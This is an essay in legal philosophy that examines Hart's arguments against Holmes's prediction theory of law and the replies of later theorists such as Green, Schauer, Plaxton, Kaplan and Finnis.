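If Holmes was only advising students, two of Hart's arguments do not apply to him. One is the objection about the judge who predicts his own order, because advice on how to serve clients involves no claim about what judges mean. The other is the argument about the official scorer, because someone who thinks high courts can flounder does not believe they are playing scorer's discretion. Both arguments still work against anyone who defines law as whatever courts decide.

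The bribed court raises a different issue, which is what the word "duty" means. A teacher can tell students to predict judgments without taking a position on its meaning. But Holmes did take a position when he said that a duty is nothing but a prediction, and he said much the same about rights in 1918. Hart's argument applies to those statements even if Holmes meant the bad man as a joke.

On either reading, Hart's puzzled man casts doubt on how useful the bad man's viewpoint is. Luban imagines a client who asks what he must do to comply with the American law on workplace safety. A lawyer who thought like the bad man would tell him that inspectors visit fewer than four per cent of workplaces a year and need a warrant to enter without his consent. The client would learn how to evade the law, though he had asked how to obey it. Rodes similarly complains that Holmes leaves out the many potential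 clients who want to be law-abiding. Priel answers that Holmes asked students to take the bad man's viewpoint only for a moment, to clear their minds. That is a good defence of the exercise, but a student who went no further than that viewpoint could not help the puzzled man.

Hart also pointed out that predictions usually depend on people's acceptance of rules. To predict what a judge will do about the broken contract, a student has to know which rules the judge accepts and how he would reason from them. Even if her client is a bad man, she will have to spend much of her time thinking like a judge, although Twining says that Holmes wanted to move students away from the standpoint of the appeal court judge.

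## Can a prediction theory survive Hart's argument?

Most legal philosophers think that Hart won the argument. Tuzet's *What Is Wrong with Legal Realism* (2013) says they came to see realism as flawed mainly because it lacks the internal point of view. But Hart sometimes read his opponents carelessly. In *The Best Laid Plans* (2010), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer criticizes Hart's "cartoonish misreading" of the realists and adds that even Hart's admirers found him careless with other people's work. A fair test of Hart's argument therefore needs a better prediction theory than the one he attacked.

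### Predicting a pattern

In *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View* (2014), the legal philosopher Michael Green defines a prediction theorist as someone who holds that a statement about the law, such as "The Securities Exchange Act is valid law", predicts the behaviour and attitudes of people in a community. In *The Real Legal Realism* (2013), a review for Jotwell, he distinguishes this view from the "decision theory", which holds that the law about a set of facts is whatever judgment the court will give when it hears the case. For a prediction theorist, by contrast, the law consists of patterns in what judges and other officials do.

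If the seller of the machine bribes the judge and wins, a decision theorist has to say that he never owed the $250. A prediction theorist of Green's kind can say that he did owe it, because courts regularly award damages against sellers who do what he did, and one corrupt judge does not change that. The same answer works for the man who flees the country and for the court that makes an honest mistake. Hart's examples of the bribed court and the official scorer are therefore much weaker objections to this kind of theory. They would be strong again if bribery became so common that no pattern remained, but then Hart too would doubt that much of a legal system was left.

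Green concludes that when Hart rejected the decision theory, he had not yet rejected the prediction theory. Some realists, especially Jerome Frank, sometimes held the decision theory, but Green can't find it in the book on legal rules that Karl Llewellyn began in 1938 and abandoned two years later.

Because Green's definition includes attitudes, his prediction theorist also differs from Hart's observer at the junction. The observer records only that cars stop, while the theorist can predict that drivers will treat the red light as a standard and criticise those who ignore it. Green also argues that Hart's own theory involves prediction. A judge who says that the US Constitution is law presupposes a shared practice among officials, which Green thinks amounts to predicting what they will say and do. Hart would object that what a speaker takes for granted is not part of what she means, but Green's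 prediction theory is now quite close to Hart's.

Llewellyn and Hart still differ over which rules count as law. Llewellyn counted a rule as law if it regularly determined official decisions, even if it failed the tests that officials said they were using. If every court in a state quietly dismissed charges against drivers less than five miles an hour over the limit, Llewellyn could treat that allowance as law, while Hart would look first to the statute.

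### Why a judge's "must" may be suspect

Green thinks Hart's fundamental disagreement with prediction theorists is about officials. For Hart, there is no law unless officials take the internal point of view, and so make internal statements. Prediction theorists think law can exist without either, and they consider internal statements morally suspect.

Green's account of the realist Felix Cohen helps explain the suspicion. Cohen wanted a judge first to find out how officials in fact deal with cases like the one before her, and then to ask on moral grounds what she ought to do about it. In the machine case, she would discover that courts award $250, but she would still have to decide whether to award it herself. She might do so because the buyer had relied on the promise, or because courts should treat similar sellers alike.

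Hart's judge says that the seller must pay and gives the rule as her reason. A follower of Cohen would say that she has gone from a fact about what officials do to a conclusion about whom to use force against, skipping the moral question in between. On Hart's account, she can accept the rule without thinking it morally right, so she may never have asked that question.

The danger is easier to see with a cruel law. An American judge in the 1850s who said "I must return this man to his owner" could treat the statute as settling what he should do. If he had said "courts here return people like this man", he would still have had to decide whether to do the same. Green finds a psychological version of this worry in Frank, who thought judges who feel compelled by a rule are looking for a father figure to release them from adult responsibility.

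This gives the prediction theorist an answer to Hart's objection that a judge who predicts has given no reason for her order. Cohen could agree and say that her reason has to come from morality. But judges do cite legal rules as reasons. Saying that they are really making forecasts misdescribes what they mean, even if they would do better to talk differently. Only a proposal for reforming legal language survives Hart's argument here, and that is very different from Holmes's claim that a duty is nothing but a prediction.

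The reform would also be hard to carry out. If Cohen's judge decides that courts ought to be consistent, follows the existing pattern for that reason, and criticises colleagues who depart from it, she has accepted the rule in Hart's sense. If she and her colleagues instead weigh every case afresh, there may be little pattern left to predict. Llewellyn seems to have noticed a similar difficulty. According to Green, he suggested that nobody engaged in legal justification could consistently keep to a purely predictive approach.

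### Claus on lawmakers

Laurence Claus defends a recent prediction theory in his book *Law's Evolution and Human Understanding* and extends it to lawmakers. He holds that Congress was predicting what Americans would think and do when it passed the Securities Exchange Act. Green calls this highly implausible and argues that it does not follow from the rest of Claus's theory.

If a legislature lowers the speed limit and everybody ignores the change, we say that the drivers broke the law, not that the legislature made a bad forecast. Claus could reply that an enactment is a forecast that helps to make itself true, as when a host announces that dinner will be at eight. But the guests arrive at eight because they let the host settle the time, and nobody treats a weather forecaster that way. Claus doesn't need to claim that enactments are forecasts, because a lawyer who says that the Act is valid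 may be making a prediction about Americans even if Congress was doing something else when it passed the Act.

Claus also argues against legal authority in general. Schauer rejects that argument in *Do People Obey the Law?* He says that "because I said so" is often a necessary and desirable way to organise life among people who sincerely disagree, especially when backed by a threat of sanctions. He adds that well-meaning decision-makers often cannot see their own deficiencies. That is also a reason to be less suspicious of the judge who says "must", since a judge who reopens the moral question in every case may be trusting her own judgment too much.

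### Whose viewpoint?

Perry raises a different difficulty, about Hart's method. He reads *The Path of the Law* as claiming, among its main propositions, that the bad man's point of view is the proper one from which to characterise law. Hart's objection relies on the viewpoint of people who accept the rules. But the bad man and the conscientious seller both live under the law, and Perry asks what entitles a theorist to prefer one participant's viewpoint to another's. A theorist who prefers the seller's because the law ought to guide people, or because the seller is the better citizen, has made a moral judgment. That would be awkward for Hart, who said his theory was only descriptive.

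Shapiro (2000), in *The Bad Man and the Internal Point of View*, replies that the question rests on a misreading. He argues there and again in 2006 that the internal point of view is the one from which the law appears to impose obligations, not simply the insider's. Shapiro thinks that every major positivist before Hart left it out. The Danish jurist Alf Ross, for example, combined Austin's approach with Kelsen's. He thought that legal rules direct courts to use sanctions, and that calling a rule valid means predicting that the courts will follow it.

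On this reading, Hart is complaining that his predecessors described some attitudes to law and omitted another, not favouring one kind of participant. This seems a good answer to Perry's question if the question is meant as an objection to Hart's case against Holmes, but it does not explain why every theorist has to be interested in obligation. An economist who wants to know how often sellers will break contracts may need only the $250 and the chance of a lawsuit. Perry's challenge therefore narrows Hart's conclusion without damaging it. Prediction fails as a general account of law, but it may be enough for someone with a more limited question.

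### Are there enough puzzled men?

In *(Re)Taking Hart*, Schauer (2006) wondered whether Hart had focused on the wrong person, since his focus on the puzzled man would be odd if research showed that most people are more like the bad man. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Schauer calls Holmes's word "bad" unfortunate, because plenty of decent people want to predict what the law will do to them. He complains that philosophers after Hart have looked only for features that any possible legal system must have, and have therefore neglected coercion, which nearly all legal systems use but which is not strictly necessary.

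Schauer took the question further in *The Force of Law* (2015). Mark Greenberg explains the argument in his review of the book, *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016). A woman who never assaults anyone because she thinks assault is wrong does what the law requires, but on Schauer's view the law has not affected her behaviour. To find people who obey the law just because it is the law, we have to look at cases where it requires something they consider wrong. Schauer sees little evidence of such obedience and concludes that the law changes behaviour mainly by coercion.

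The evidence for the puzzled man is disputed. New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law* agrees with Schauer that Hart merely asserted that the puzzled man exists, but points to the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, which found that people obey even without coercive sanctions. This doesn't settle the matter on Schauer's test, because people who obey without fear may be following their own morals. But the test is severe, because Hart's puzzled man need not be willing to do something he thinks wrong.

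Greenberg argues that a law can also change what people have moral reason to do, a possibility Schauer overlooks. Suppose a town bans watering gardens during a drought. A resident who considers the ban unnecessary might still let his lawn die, because his neighbours have given up theirs and it would be unfair to keep his green. He is neither a bad man in Schauer's sense, since he is not afraid of a fine, nor a puzzled man, since he is not obeying simply because it is the law. A shortage of puzzled men therefore would not show that most people are bad men.

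Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, defended him on this point. In *Hart and the Concepts of Law*, Dworkin writes that Hart was asking how we are to decide what the law permits or requires, and so naturally imagined people who cared about the answer. Because Hart regarded this question as conceptual, Dworkin thinks the number of such people could not undermine his choice to imagine them. Dworkin distinguishes this question from the sociological one of what makes something a legal system rather than another form of social control.

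Dworkin's answer protects Hart's argument against Holmes. One puzzled man who asks whether his $100 is a fine or a tax is enough to show that the two words differ in meaning. A country full of bad men would not be a counterexample either, because Hart requires only its officials to accept the rules. But Hart also claimed that people mainly use law to plan their lives out of court, and that sanctions are not "the normal motive for obedience" but a guarantee for those who obey voluntarily (p. 198). These are empirical claims, and Hart gave no evidence for them. Schauer does damage Hart's picture of ordinary life under law, but not his analysis of legal statements.

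### The bad man in criminal law

In *The Challenge of the Bad Man* (*McGill Law Journal*, 2012), Plaxton agrees that Hart was making a conceptual claim, but argues that the bad man is still a better guide than the puzzled man on some questions about criminal law. The puzzled man only wants to know whether an act is a crime, while the bad man also needs to know whether the police will arrest him and what the prosecutor will charge. Thinking about crime from the bad man's position therefore makes it easier to notice how much discretion these officials have.

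Plaxton finds this concern in other writers on criminal law. Douglas Husak objects to the spread of criminal offences partly because prosecutors have so much choice over charges that citizens can't weigh the consequences of breaking the law. Meir Dan-Cohen considers a system of "acoustic separation", in which the public hears the rules of conduct but not the rules that officials use to decide cases. For instance, the public might hear only that theft is a crime, while courts excuse people who stole under threat. Dan-Cohen sees a kind of brutality in hiding such rules from people who obey only to avoid sanctions. According to Plaxton, Hart also assumed in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that some of the people subject to criminal law think like the bad man.

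Plaxton also doubts Hart's contrast between being obliged to do something and having an obligation to do it. He cites Schauer's observation that people often use the two expressions interchangeably. He admits that this usage may only reflect loose thinking, but concludes that a theory of obligation should not rely heavily on usage. This objection weakens Hart's gunman example but does not affect his argument about judges' reasons.

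None of this amounts to a prediction theory of law. We can complain that a prosecutor ignored an offence or chose too serious a charge only if we know what the offences are before anyone brings a charge. Plaxton's examples also support Luban's point that the bad man has to predict more than what courts will do.

### The judge who does it for the money

If only officials have to accept the law, it matters a great deal what counts as acceptance. Hart allowed people to accept rules out of long-term self-interest, so a judge who applies the law only for his salary seems to qualify. But the bad man who keeps a contract to save money is also acting out of self-interest, and it is not obvious why Hart should say that the judge takes the internal point of view and the bad man does not.

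Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, distinguishes using a standard from seeing reasons in its favour. People who eat breakfast cereal with a spoon use that practice as a standard for judging particular breakfasts, and think it inappropriate to scoop the cereal up by hand. They need not think there are good reasons for having the standard. Kaplan argues that Neil MacCormick and Richard Holton confused the two when they concluded that judges must see moral reasons in favour of the law they accept.

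On Kaplan's reading, the judge may have adopted the standard because of his salary, but the salary isn't part of the standard. When he hears the machine case, he judges the seller's conduct by the rule about damages, and he would say that a colleague who ignored the rule had decided wrongly. The bad man doesn't judge anyone's conduct by the rule, including his own.

This works for a judge who took the job for the money and then applies the rules as he finds them, but not for one who asks in every case which decision will protect his salary, and who would take a bribe if he were sure nobody would find out. The second judge treats the rule only as a sign of what will annoy his employers. Hart would have to class him with the bad man, whatever he says in court.

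Brian Leiter's reading of Hart makes that line harder to draw. In *The Most Important Problem of Contemporary Legal Philosophy*, a blog post about his paper *Back to Hart*, Leiter traces Hart's idea of acceptance to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being in a mental state just meant behaving in certain ways or being disposed to do so. On this reading, judges take the internal point of view if they say that colleagues must use certain tests of validity, criticise those who don't, and so on. There is no further question about whether they privately mean it.

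Leiter says that few philosophers now think about the mind this way, so modern readers object that a judge could do all this for the money. He doubts that judges in wicked regimes were pretending. The Nazi judge Roland Freisler declared that the requirements of law were requirements of decency, and Leiter thinks it would be surprising if he had kept up a pretence for so long in the face of defeat. Leiter may well be right about Freisler, but a fanatic's sincerity is weak evidence that judges in less extreme settings are sincere.

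If Leiter is right about Hart, a prediction theorist could state every fact about officials that Hart could. An observer can predict who will criticise whom and who will say "ought", and Green's definition already covers attitudes as well as behaviour. But predicting that a judge will give the rule as her reason is still different from giving the rule as a reason oneself.

The natural law philosopher John Finnis presses Hart on what kind of reason it is. He complains that Hart paid too little attention to practical reasoning, in which people argue to a decision from premises, at least one of which must be about what is good or right. The judge in the machine case knows that officials follow a rule under which sellers who break their contracts owe damages. That fact alone doesn't let him conclude that this seller ought to pay. Wanting his salary gives him a motive for making the order, but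 he can hardly offer it to the seller as a justification. Finnis therefore treats the person who regards the law as morally binding as the central case, and self-interested acceptance as a watered-down version.

Kaplan defends Hart by arguing that a theory of law must explain how people treat rules as giving reasons, which Hart's theory can do and Austin's can't, but need not show that those reasons are real. This succeeds as a defence of Hart's account of legal language. But Hart objected to prediction theories on the ground that judges treat the breach of a rule as justifying the penalty, and he never explained what would make it a justification. That omission damages his argument more than anything in Perry or Schauer does, though it doesn't help Holmes, because a prediction wouldn't justify the penalty either. Cohen saw the same problem and told judges to look outside the law for a justification,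 using their own moral judgment. Finnis wants to find one within the law, and so gives up the separation of law and morals that Holmes and Hart were both trying to keep.
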